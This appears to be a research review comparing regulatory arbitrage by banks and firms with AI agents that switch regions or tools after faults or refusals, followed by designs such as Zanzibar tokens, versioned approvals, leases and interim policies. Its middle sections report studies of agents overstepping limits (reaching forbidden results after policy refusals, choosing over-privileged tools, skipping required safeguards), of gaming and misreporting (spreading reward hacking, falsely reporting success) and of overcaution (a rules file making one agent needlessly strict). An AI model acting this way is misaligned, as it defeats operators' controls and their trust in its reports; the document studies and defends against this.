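Large banks that operate in many states often prefer a national charter, even though it means the more lenient state examiners never examine them, because it spares them from dealing with a different regulator in each state. Chase Manhattan switched to a state charter in 1995, but its successor, JPMorgan Chase, returned to a national charter in 2004. For these banks, the savings from having a single supervisor may outweigh the benefits of a lenient one.

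### Where international banks send their money

A bank can take advantage of differences in regulation without changing its own supervisor, by lending more in countries with lighter rules. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, combined three worldwide surveys of bank regulation with data on how much banks from 26 countries had lent to and invested in 120 others between 1996 and 2007.

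One country's bank claims on another grew by an average of 2.9% a year. Other things being equal, claims grew about 2.25 percentage points faster on the recipient country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than on the one with the most. Claims also grew about one percentage point faster when capital requirements in the banks' home country were one standard deviation stricter.

These patterns do not prove that regulation caused the flows, since governments may also change their rules in response to the flows. Houston and colleagues tried to rule this out using country characteristics, such as latitude and ethnic diversity, that they argue influence regulation without directly affecting bank flows. That is a strong assumption, because geography can affect trade and therefore demand for foreign loans. But the results also held when they compared changes in regulation with changes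 in flows.

Lenient regulation attracted much more money to countries with strong property rights and creditor rights than to countries where these were weak. A bank gains little from a relaxed supervisor if it cannot collect its debts. In the analysis of inflows alone, strengthening creditor rights by one standard deviation raised the annual growth of inflows by 6 percentage points, while going from the most to the least restrictive rules on banks' activities raised it by only 2.6 points.

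Banks' decisions about where to open offices also suggest that they favor lenient regulators. Houston and colleagues found that, among 301 large banks, those from strict countries were more likely to have a branch or subsidiary in a country with lighter rules. Temesvary (2023), in *The Role of Regulatory Arbitrage in U.S. Banks' International Lending Flows*, followed the most internationally active US banks across 82 countries from 2003 to 2013 and found that they were significantly more likely to enter markets with laxer capital and disclosure requirements.

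Banks can also enter another country by buying a bank there. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) compares 916 cross-border acquisitions with 7,297 domestic ones between 1995 and 2012. In the cross-border deals, the buyer's home country tended to have stricter regulation than the country of the bank it bought. But about nine in ten acquisitions were domestic, and the buyers that went abroad did not necessarily choose the countries with the weakest regulation. In a summary of the research, Taboada attributes the pattern mainly to strict rules at home pushing banks abroad.

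Karolyi and Taboada also found that, around the announcements, the target banks' shares and the combined value of buyer and target rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country. They see this as evidence for a benign form of arbitrage, in which buyers escape needlessly costly rules and bring sound supervision with them. The evidence is inconclusive because share prices don't measure the effects on people who own no shares. Shareholders may also gain from a deal that lets a bank take risks that taxpayers will have to cover.

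### California's limit on emissions

In 2013, California began to cap the greenhouse gases that large industrial plants could emit. Companies had to hold permits for their emissions. They received some permits free and had to buy others. No other state had a comparable rule for all industries, so a company with plants in several states could avoid part of the cost by producing outside California.

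Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, followed 2,806 plants belonging to 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. They grouped the companies by how easily each could raise money, using pre-2010 measures such as size, debt and credit ratings. They compared California plants with the same companies' plants outside California, and then compared those outside plants with the plants of companies that had none in California.

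| Companies | Emissions in California | Emissions in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Financially constrained | down 33% | up 29% |
| Unconstrained | no significant change | no significant change |

With stricter statistical controls, the changes for constrained companies shrink to 28% and 18%. Constrained companies with plants both in and outside California increased their total emissions by about 21%, so the rule had the opposite of its intended effect on them. They had moved production rather than changed how much they emitted per dollar of sales.

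The simple formula does not explain why only constrained companies reacted, since a company with plenty of money also saves by avoiding the permits. Bartram and colleagues argue that such a company was already running every profitable plant. Its California plants remained profitable under the new rule, so it had no reason to stop using them. A company that struggles to borrow cannot afford to run all its plants fully, so it has to choose between them. When the permits made its California plants less profitable, it favored its plants elsewhere.

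Faster growth elsewhere is an unlikely explanation, because California's economy grew faster than the average of other states after 2013. The researchers also repeated the analysis as if Texas or Louisiana had introduced the rule and found no similar shift. But only a few dozen companies could have produced the result, because just 70 of the 511 had plants both in California and elsewhere, and roughly half of those were constrained.

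### Closing one gap can widen the use of another

National bank supervisors sometimes agree to share information or inspect banks together. This makes it harder for a bank to hide risks in participating countries, but not in others. *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (2025), based on 268 such agreements, reports that banking groups respond by moving loans and risk to subsidiaries in countries without an agreement. On average, this distorts a country's foreign lending by 21%, and the effect is larger where supervision is weak.

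Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner (2025), in *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects*, studied what happens to the companies that receive the diverted loans. Suppose a bank is based in one country and has subsidiaries in Chile and Mexico. If its home supervisor signs an agreement with Mexico, the bank has fewer opportunities to take risks there and may lend more in Chile. Economic conditions in Chile probably did not cause the agreement, so a later change in the bank's lending in Chile is likely to be an effect of it.

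In a sample of 1,617 loans to 797 companies, the subsidiaries offered larger loans at lower interest rates when agreements covered more of their group's business elsewhere. A one standard deviation increase in coverage raised lending by nearly two standard deviations. This effect is surprisingly large, so its direction is probably more reliable than its exact size.

The money went mainly to financially sound companies and existing customers, and the borrowers invested more and earned higher profits. Arbitrage can therefore benefit the place that receives the money. But the same shift can make the financial system less stable, so Beck and colleagues do not conclude that arbitrage is desirable overall. They suggest that the benefits may help explain why some countries keep looser standards.

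For an operator with several enforcement points, the diversion matters more than the benefit to borrowers. If the operator fixes the delay in region C, an agent that had been sending laptop orders there might relabel them as spare parts and send them to region B, so the operator would have to check B as well.

### When a large shift is likely

Firms shift most readily when they don't have to set up anything new. The constrained companies in California mainly moved production to plants they already owned that did similar work. None of the companies in the sample closed a plant during the study period. Electricity suppliers can shift even more easily, by importing power into California over existing lines.

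The cost of changing charters depends little on a bank's size, so switching is relatively cheaper for a large bank. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were also more lenient towards larger banks. The examiners might have feared losing these banks, but they might also have been lenient because large banks pay higher fees, employ more people and are harder to assess.

A firm also needs room for the activity in the other place. Bartram and colleagues found a large shift in California when they compared the constrained companies' plants with similar plants elsewhere that had much spare capacity, and almost none when they compared them with plants that had little. The estimates were 46% and 2%, read in the same way as the 33% above. They could measure capacity only roughly, by the number of employees per dollar of sales, but a crude measure alone is unlikely to explain such a wide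 gap.

Finally, a firm has no reason to move unless it knows that enforcement differs between venues, though it may still benefit by chance from a difference it hasn't noticed. California published its rule in advance, and patent owners knew which judge they would get if they sued in Waco, Texas. State banking departments often advertise that they are more accessible than federal supervisors. Banks' reported expenses, profits and bad loans began to change in the two quarters before a federal inspection, which suggests that they were preparing for the stricter examiner.

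### What carries over to software agents

An agent can meet all three conditions more easily than a bank. Its cost of moving, *c*, can be close to zero, so even a small difference in enforcement makes moving worthwhile. If the penalty is 100, for example, reducing the chance of incurring it from 20% to 19% lowers the expected penalty by 1. The agent can detect such a difference from its own refusals.

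Operators can control spare capacity more directly than the other conditions. Fifteen companies in the California study had plants only in that state, so they could not shift production to a plant outside it. An agent with credentials for only one region is similarly limited, even if computing power is available in other regions.

Just as firms are attracted to strong property rights, the purchasing agent needs a region where suppliers can deliver the laptops, however weak the checks there are. It may therefore prefer a reliable, well-connected region with one lenient check to the region with the weakest policy overall. Not every switch is harmful. An agent that sends a genuine order for spare parts through region B is using the exemption as the company intended.

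The comparison with banks is weaker for penalties. A larger fine gives a bank a reason to stay or comply, but an agent has no assets to lose, so its choice changes only if the company that runs it trains, instructs or restricts it differently. The agent may instead try to avoid refusals or delays, in which case a stricter check in one region could make it more likely to try another.

Firms also have lawyers who can advise against a move and managers who must approve it. These studies observed such decisions over months and years, mostly in response to lasting differences between rules or supervisors. They provide no direct evidence about gaps that last 60 seconds, or about software that retries a refused request in another region regardless of why it was refused.

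Some firms moved and others stayed, but AI agents may not split in the same way. Companies differ in their finances, locations and management, so a new rule rarely makes all of them move. Thousands of copies of one agent, however, may share the same model and instructions. If one copy tends to switch regions after a refusal, most of the others may too, and if it tends to stop and ask, the difference between regional policies might go almost unexploited.

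## Do AI agents switch to a less guarded route when one is blocked?

Agents tested in 2026 often switched, but the rates range from almost never to every time. They depend on the model, on whether the agent met a fault or a refusal, and on whether an error message pointed to an alternative. Some switches are also perfectly proper. Suppose the purchasing agent cannot place its laptop order through region A:

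- If region A is out of service and the agent orders through region B, which applies the same limit, it has taken another permitted route.
- If the agent orders through region C because no manager has to approve there, and nobody has told it not to, it has taken a route with weaker checks.
- If region A replies that company policy forbids the purchase without approval, and the agent buys the laptops through region C anyway, it has broken an explicit prohibition.

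### Rerouting within the rules

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how security restrictions affect coding agents. Its test, Boundary-Bench, adds restrictions to 89 existing command-line tasks. Twelve agents, each a language model paired with the program that runs it, attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction. The first level had no restrictions, and the second removed administrator rights. The third also limited internet access to approved addresses and let the agents write to only a few folders.

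At the strictest level, 2,051 trials had complete records of blocked actions, and the agent was blocked at least once in 675 of them (33%). Agents were especially persistent about internet access. Trials that hit the network block averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for missing administrator rights. Some of the network refusals may have been attempts to reach different addresses rather than retries. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports similar persistence after tool faults. In up to 22.2% of trials, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row, though they rarely repeated the exact request.

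The restrictions hardly ever made agents stop early. The table covers the 82 tasks that agents could still complete under the strictest level.

| Outcome (% of runs) | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5 | 66.9 | 65.1 |
| Early stop | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Ran out of time | 12.0 | 14.5 | 16.4 |

An early stop here means a failed run that was among the shortest tenth for its task. An agent that gave up late in a long run would be counted in one of the other two rows of failures, so 2.7% probably understates how often agents gave up.

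Davidovich and colleagues examined rerouting in detail for only one agent, GPT-5.6 Luna running in OpenAI's Codex, on two tasks. They ran each task 100 times under the strictest level and read all 200 records. The median cost of a run had roughly tripled, and they attributed 97% of the increase to the agent finding another way to do the work after a block. The 97% does not measure how many agents reroute.

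Most of this rerouting was probably legitimate. Nobody had told the agents about the policy, so each block looked like an ordinary error. For 32 of the 82 solvable tasks, the restrictions broke the benchmark's reference solution, but the researchers found another that complied. For example, an agent that could not download a software package from one site could often get it from an approved one. If it had stopped at the first error, it would have failed a task it was allowed to complete. The operating system also enforced the restrictions on everything the agent started, so a method that worked was normally permitted. The purchasing company cannot assume this, because a payment it has forbidden may still go through in region C.

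Some benchmarks count switching as the correct response. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) creates three situations: the original tool works again after a retry, the agent has to switch to an equivalent tool, or no usable tool remains and the agent should stop. Tool failures lowered success in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points, so robustness to faults is worth improving.

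Chen and colleagues' scoring and training, however, gave credit for completing tasks and none for stopping correctly. The simulated failures included authorisation errors. An agent trained this way could learn to treat a denial of permission like a technical fault, although they did not test for that.

### Choosing a route with weaker checks

An agent can pick a less guarded route without disobeying anyone. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had ordinary permissions, and the other three had more power than the task needed, such as access to more data or the ability to skip a safeguard. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have worked.

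The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one to try. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, reached 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. In tasks where the powerful tools skipped a safeguard, rates ranged from 0.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 87.1% for Qwen3-8B.

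Repeated errors made switching more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two in 35 tasks. This suggests that two temporary outages could do more than the incentive to avoid approval to push the purchasing agent towards a weakly guarded region.

Agents may switch less if they can see how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the 544 tasks with eight models and labelled each tool, for example "write, cost 3/10". One task was to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The ordinary tools made the change with the usual validation and audit log, while the powerful ones had far more authority than the change required.

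The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels with irrelevant information did not help. But on most models, the labels alone mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to use the least power necessary worked better. In the most successful combination, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so the exact rates may be out of date.

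In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that, unlike those in ToolPrivBench, required a particular safeguard, such as scanning a file before uploading it or backing up a file before changing it. They ran seven models on twelve kinds of task and made some tools fail temporarily. They counted a run as having lost its protection if the agent carried out the sensitive step without the required safeguard.

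| | No faults | Random faults | Faults aimed at the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that lost protection at any point | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| Runs that lost protection after a fault | – | 9 of 247 (3.6%) | 41 of 249 (16.5%) |

In a third of the runs (first column), agents skipped the safeguard even though nothing had failed, so a blocked route cannot explain all the unguarded actions. The gap between 3.6% and 16.5% is also partly due to how often agents met a fault.

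Results varied widely between models. DeepSeek Flash kept its protection in all 36 runs with faults aimed at the safeguard. GPT-4.1 mini never lost protection after a fault, but only because it usually skipped the safeguard from the start (in 25 of 36 runs). Of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, 39 still completed the task, so a company that checked only whether the laptops had arrived would miss most of these cases.

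Agents can lose protection more often when a safeguard fails repeatedly. In a second experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost protection in 7 of 36 runs when the safeguard could fail once, in 16 when it could fail twice and in 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend. Offering an approved alternative can also help agents finish their tasks. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the software refused every unprotected action, but 21 of 33 when the software also pointed it to an approved alternative.

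*From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites even higher rates from a related study, *Recovery Gone Too Far* by Wang and colleagues, in which agents crossed a task's boundary in 23 to 97% of risky scenarios. In these scenarios, an ordinary fault such as a rate limit led the agent to call a substitute tool. Whether the substitute was acceptable depended on circumstances the agent could have checked, such as whether the action would delete a colleague's work. The range covers only scenarios in which switching was risky, not all faults.

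Agents may also respond differently depending on whether their normal tool is temporarily unavailable or has failed permanently. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) compares the two cases. Temporary unavailability did not consistently increase the use of a risky alternative, and the rate stayed flat in 15 of 21 test combinations. Permanent failure generally increased it. Three combinations, all in cybersecurity, followed a different pattern because the models often went straight to the risky tool without trying the normal one.

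This distinction matters for the purchasing agent because a request for approval is a delay rather than a dead end. If region A reports that a manager will decide by 14:00, the agent may be more likely to wait than if A returns only an error. An approval request that nobody answers might gradually become a dead end.

### Acting after an explicit refusal

Lian and colleagues tested whether agents distinguish a refusal from a fault. They wrote 43 scenarios in which an agent's first tool call failed and a second tool could achieve the same result. The error message either reported a technical fault or said that the organisation's policy forbade the result, in which case switching tools meant breaking an explicit prohibition. They also varied whether the message ended with a hint naming the second tool, like the hints developers write to help agents recover from faults.

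The table gives the percentage of runs in which nine models used the second tool to achieve the result, across the 35 scenarios with everyday requests.

| Model | Fault, no hint | Refusal, no hint | Refusal with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 38 | 29 | 100 |
| kimi-k2.6 | 67 | 30 | 88 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 50 | 22 | 86 |
| gpt-5-nano | 65 | 15 | 77 |
| gpt-6-luna | 53 | 19 | 75 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 17 | 3 | 72 |
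| gpt-5.6-luna | 21 | 4 | 46 |
| kimi-k3 | 55 | 18 | 17 |
| deepseek-flash | 27 | 6 | 3 |

Every model switched routes less often after a clear refusal than after a fault, but a one-sentence hint cancelled much of this effect for seven of the nine. Higher stakes did not make the models more careful. With the hint, they achieved the forbidden result in 62% of runs in high-risk scenarios and 48% in low-risk ones, though only three scenarios were low-risk.

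The researchers wrote these hints themselves, but similar ones are common. Lian and colleagues counted 403 different refusal messages in public policy files for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, and at least 62 pointed the agent to another way to continue. Most of this advice was harmless. But a payment service could easily make the mistake of adding "if this region is unavailable, try another" to every error message, including policy refusals.

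These rates probably do not carry over to the strongest agents, because all nine models were low-cost and several ran with reasoning switched off. The tools were also simulated, so the researchers ran another test with real software and a single file-sharing rule. With the hint, gpt-4o-mini broke the rule in 9 of 10 runs and told the user each time that the task had succeeded. Without the hint, it stopped in all 10 runs.

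In 21 of their 40 runs, the other two models in that test immediately used a tool the policy didn't cover, so they never received a refusal. In the 9 runs where they were refused, they never produced the forbidden result. An agent can therefore use a gap in the policy without switching routes. If the purchasing agent happened to try region C first, the company's records would show an approved order and nothing suspicious before it.

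Attempts were much rarer in a test of commercial coding agents. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) examined whether a one-page rules file in a software project restrains the agents that read it. Only three of the four agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, faced the four security boundaries. One was a service that refused a request, next to an older route that the documentation marked "do not use". The others were a destructive shortcut, an instruction planted in the material the agent read, and a recommendation to install an invented software package.

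At the first three boundaries, an external gate checked requests against a fixed list and blocked the forbidden ones. Agents tried to cross in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it, and the gate blocked all 11 forbidden requests. All 5 were among OpenCode's 30 runs (17%). Claude Code and Codex CLI made no attempts in their combined 60 runs, but a true rate of about 5% could still produce that result by chance.

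The refused service most closely matches the purchasing agent's situation. With the gate, an agent tried the forbidden older route in 1 of 30 runs, and in all 30 it eventually stopped and reported the refusal. Without a gate, and with a neutral file that contained no rules, an agent used the older route in 1 of 15 runs.

Because of a scripting error, the study cannot show whether the rules file reduces successful crossings when nothing else stops the agent, which was its main question about boundaries. Dhuri planned to run all the agents both with and without the gate, but the script ran those with the rules file and those with no file only behind the gate. The gate's replies also identified it as a gate, which may have discouraged further attempts. In the 45 runs with the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7, and the service itself refused 3 of those. This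 gives some idea of what a gate would have had to stop, but does not measure the effect of the rules.

The rules file also lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, when the agent applied one of the file's rules more strictly than the tasks required. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

Several differences could explain why Dhuri saw so few attempts. Dhuri's agents were full commercial products, most of them running on stronger models, and the refusals did not recommend an alternative. In the refused-service test, the documentation also marked the alternative itself as forbidden, whereas Lian and colleagues' agents learned only that the result was forbidden. If that difference matters, a company might do better to tell its agent "do not send a refused order to another region" than to rely on a refusal from region A. Nobody has compared the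 two approaches in one experiment, and neither replaces a check in region C.

### How one agent's discovery can become common practice

Even if few agents look for a gap, others may copy an agent that finds one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

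In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When they worked in a team with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. The models differed here too, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Catching the first cheat did not fully stop the others. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat but left the cheats visible in the record, 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents cut the overall share of cheats from 30% to 12%.

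A shared order history could have a similar effect on purchasing agents. From an entry showing that region C accepted a 4,000-euro laptop order, other agents can learn that the route works, and they may also conclude that the company allows it. Only one agent in a hundred might find the route on its own, but if agents read one another's records, all of them could soon know about it. Removing the order from the history, or adding a clear warning, might then be as important as reversing the payment.

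The comparison is limited because Vaid's agents could pass the faulty test only by cheating, while a purchasing agent can ask a manager. Most of the experiments also began with a cheat that the researcher had planted. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The habit did not always persist, as the rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

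### Choosing between regions

No published experiment appears to let agents choose among regions or jurisdictions with different rules. One of Lian and colleagues' scenarios involves deploying a service and its data outside the EU against company policy, but it tests whether the agent obeys a refusal, not whether it compares several regions and picks the most lenient.

Existing results make it plausible that some agents would use a lenient region. An agent may treat a region as another way to complete the task, much like a second tool. Agents that switch tools after a fault might well switch regions after one, and a helpful error message could lead some to switch after a refusal.

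The results do not show how often this would happen. Agents in ToolPrivBench could tell from the descriptions which tools were powerful, but an agent cannot tell from a region's name how strict its checks are. It might therefore have less reason to prefer region C, but also less warning that using it is wrong. Agents could also take a difference between national laws more seriously than a difference between tools, or might not notice the legal difference at all.

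During a short window, an agent may keep using a permission without looking for a lenient region. *CoSec* (2026), a test of agents in shared communities, classifies 795 security failures that followed a change in permissions. In 19.4% of them, the agent kept acting on a permission that had been restricted, and in 29.9% it carried on with earlier memory, jobs or transactions. These percentages cover only failures, so they don't show how likely an agent is to ignore a change. They do suggest that some orders would reach region C during its 60-second window because the agent was finishing what it had started.

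## Which designs stop outdated copies of a policy from permitting forbidden actions?

A new spending limit takes time to reach region C, and an agent may send an order there before the update arrives. The company can keep the outdated copy from deciding that order by making region C fetch newer data, reject approvals given under an earlier policy, or stop approving orders once its copy reaches a certain age. These methods usually add some delay or block some orders that the policy allows.

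### Tokens that rule out an old permission list

Google's internal permission system, Zanzibar, holds more than two trillion permission entries for services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube, with copies in over 30 locations. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) explains how the system prevents the "new enemy" problem, in which a person who has lost access to a document can still read what others add later. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add a confidential paragraph. Without this protection, Bob could read the new paragraph by opening the document in a region that still has the old list.

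Zanzibar prevents this with a token that the document service stores next to the new text:

1. When Alice removes Bob, the database gives her change a timestamp, say 10:00:00.
2. Before saving Charlie's paragraph, the document service asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit. Zanzibar answers from the latest data and returns a token with a later timestamp, say 10:00:20.
3. The service saves the paragraph and the token in a single step, so that neither can exist without the other.
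4. When Bob opens the document, the service sends the token along with the permission check. Zanzibar has to answer from data that is complete up to 10:00:20 or later, which includes Bob's removal.

A region whose copy is older than the token must fetch newer data from another region before answering, so it cannot apply the list that still includes Bob. This works only if the timestamps reflect the true order of events. Google's database guarantees that a change gets a later timestamp than the changes that led to it.

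The timestamps also fix the earlier problem with the supplier contracts. A purchasing agent could read them because the "buyers" group's new access took effect before the agent's removal from the group. Zanzibar evaluates each check as of a single moment, and at any moment when buyers can read the contracts, the agent has already left the group.

Few checks have to wait for another region. Google's copies receive a progress update every 8 seconds, so a region can usually handle a check by itself if the check's token is more than 10 seconds old. During one week in December 2018, checks with these older tokens were about a hundred times as frequent as checks with newer ones, and the median time for the older-token checks peaked at roughly 3 milliseconds.

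The token protects the new paragraph but not the rest of the document. If nobody edits the document after Bob's removal, a region may briefly keep using the old list and let him in. That is tolerable for text he could have read the day before, but less so for payments, where the harm lies in the action itself. A laptop order sent at 12:00:30 also carries no token from the change at noon. An order is more like Charlie's edit, which Zanzibar always checks against the latest data. A payment service could do the same for every order, but each order might then have to wait for a message from another region, and region C could approve nothing while it was cut off.

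### Version numbers on approvals

Even a check against the latest data does not stop an order that passes just before a policy change and then waits in a queue. To catch such orders, the company can number each version of its policy and have its software write the current number on every approval. The enforcement point then rejects any approval with an older number.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that gets approval for an order under version 41. While the order is in the queue, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, and the version rises to 42. The software that submits orders compares the version numbers and rejects the order, so the agent has to apply again. Nobody edited the written policy, so a system that counted only policy edits would have let the order through.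 Shajari tested the rejection only with a simulated broker.

The version check fails if the enforcement point does not have the current version number. If region C has received neither the new limit nor the new version number, it will accept an order approved under the old version. The final check should therefore happen where the payment is carried out, against a version record that is guaranteed to be current.

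The comparison and the payment also have to form one indivisible step, as *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) points out. Otherwise the limit can change after the software compares the numbers but before it records the payment. The same paper distinguishes approvals rejected because someone has withdrawn the permission from those rejected because the data behind them has changed. Software that checked only for withdrawn permissions passed every cancellation test but failed every test in which the data changed.

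Checking several numbers separately can let through a combination that nobody approved. In an example adapted from Santos-Grueiro, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket and is still in force. Approval 4 covers version 8, the current one, but a manager has revoked it. A request that cites approval 3 and version 8 passes both checks, because the approval is in force and the version is current, even though no valid approval covers version 8. The software also has to check that the cited approval covers the cited version.

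*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well such checks protect and how much work they block. Teams of AI agents had to act after a policy change. The study tested each method on 240 cases, and in 120 of them the current policy allowed the action the task required.

| Method | Forbidden actions carried out (240 cases) | Allowed actions completed (120 cases) |
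|---|---|---|
| Use the cached policy | 120 | 0 |
| Reread the current policy | 1 | 120 |
| Reread it, then check the version | 0 | 83 |

The cached policy led to the wrong result every time, presumably because the researchers had reversed the permission in every case. The figure of 120 therefore does not measure how often cached policies are wrong in practice.

Rereading the policy prevented all but one of the forbidden actions. Adding the version check prevented that one too, but it also blocked 37 allowed actions. The check required each proposed action to be correctly tied to the policy version and to the records behind it, and only 170 of the 240 proposals were. Clerical errors can be enough to cause a refusal. In another part of the study, the software rejected an allowed action because a model had put an extra full stop in a reference.

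Much of this loss may be avoidable. When ordinary software, rather than the models, recorded where each piece of information came from, the share of complete records rose from 69% to 100%. An operator could have software fill in the version number in the same way. Newer models may also copy references more reliably than those in the study, which date from 2025 or earlier.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues submitted outdated proposals to the version check. It blocked all the forbidden actions, but the agents completed none of the 120 allowed ones, even with an error message and one chance to correct the proposal. Agents that started again from the current policy completed all 120. An operator would probably do better to give a rejected agent the current policy and have it write a new request than to ask it to repair the old one.

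### Leases that fail closed

Version checks and tokens both depend on contact with an up-to-date source. If the link to region C breaks, a lease limits how long C may rely on its copy of the policy. Region C may use its copy for, say, five minutes after it last confirmed that the copy was current. If it cannot renew the lease by then, it fails closed and refuses orders.

The company can then change its policy without hearing from region C. It sends out the new limit and waits for every region to acknowledge it. If C does not answer, the company waits five minutes, by which time C will have stopped using the old limit. Region C has to time the lease with its own clock, so the company should wait longer than five minutes in case that clock runs slow.

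Suppose C receives 300 orders an hour. The link breaks at 12:00, just after C has renewed its lease. At 12:01, the company lowers the limit above which orders need a manager's approval, and 4% of C's orders exceed the new limit. The link returns at 14:00.

| Period | What region C does | Orders within the new limit | Orders above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:01 to 12:05 | approves under the old limit | about 19 | about 1 |
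| 12:05 to 14:00 | refuses everything | 552 | 23 |

The lease stops 23 of about 24 orders that should have gone to a manager, but it also blocks 552 that needed no approval. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the orders are for. At up to 5,000 euros each, the 23 orders could total 115,000 euros, but some of the 552 might be for parts that a hospital needs the same day.

A shorter lease would reduce the time under the old limit, but it would also stop all orders whenever the link failed for longer than the lease. To keep some orders going during an outage, the company can let agents send them to regions A and B if those regions have the current policy, so that only work that depends on C has to wait. The company can also write a reduced policy for outages in advance, such as one that lets region C approve orders of up to 200 euros by itself. This is safe unless the company would want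 to forbid such small orders during the outage.

The amount of work a fail-closed rule blocks over a year depends mainly on how often checks fail. Google's services have to deny access when Zanzibar does not respond, which is one reason its designers wanted it to be so reliable. Pang and colleagues report availability above 99.999% over three years, with less than two minutes of worldwide downtime per quarter. They count a check as successful if the answer arrives within 5 seconds, or 15 seconds when it needs fresh data. An agent that gave up after one second would have a higher failure rate than they report.

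Leases on an agent's own permission have another weakness, because time is a poor measure of whether the agent still needs it. Surapani and colleagues note that a token can outlast its task or expire partway through. If a person has to approve every renewal, frequent requests cause fatigue, and people start to give broad approvals that the system remembers. Region C can renew its copy of the policy without involving anyone, so a short lease on that copy does not cause this fatigue.

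### An interim policy between the old and the new

A policy change can open a gap even when every region enforces a sensible policy throughout the rollout. Suppose a company's old policy lets an agent read customer records but not send mail to outsiders, while the new one lets it send mail to outsiders but not read the records. Neither policy lets the agent read a record and then mail it to an outsider. But if region A already has the new policy while region C still has the old one, an agent can read the records in C and send them from A.

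The company can prevent this by first introducing an interim policy that allows only actions that both the old and new policies allow. The company installs the interim policy in every region, waits until the old policy is no longer in force anywhere, and only then installs the new one.

| Stage of the rollout | Policies in force | What an agent can do by choosing its region |
|---|---|---|
| Direct change, halfway | old and new | read records and send mail |
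| First step | old and interim | read records |
| Between the steps | interim | neither |
| Second step | interim and new | send mail |

Every region allows only actions in *O* during the first step and only actions in *N* during the second. The agent can therefore never combine an action that only the old policy allows with one that only the new policy allows.

The rollout takes about twice as long, since the company has to distribute two changes and confirm the first before starting the second. To confirm it, the company needs evidence from every enforcement point, such as the gateway receipts described earlier or expired leases. Work also stops for a few minutes between the two changes, because the overlap in this example is empty and agents can neither read records nor send mail.

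A change that only tightens or only loosens a policy needs no interim version. When the company lowers the spending limit from 5,000 to 1,000 euros, the overlap between the old and new policies is the new policy itself, so the method doesn't stop region C from applying the old limit for 60 seconds.

It also does not help with information an agent already has. An agent could read the records at 11:55 and mail them at 12:20, after the rollout has finished. This would be possible even if the change took effect everywhere at the same instant. Before allowing mail, the company would have to clear whatever its agents had kept from the records.

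Network engineers have the same problem with messages in transit when the rules change. *Abstractions for Network Update* (Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with one entry switch and three filters. Filter 1 blocks remote logins by guests and unknown users, while filters 2 and 3 let everything from students and staff through. The operator wants filter 2 to take over guest traffic and filter 3 to serve all the students and staff. If she changes the entry switch first, guests reach filter 2 while it still lets everything through. If she changes filter 2 first, it blocks students who are entitled to log in. A safe order exists, but it has four steps, including waiting for filter 2 to process the messages already in transit. For some other changes, no safe order exists.

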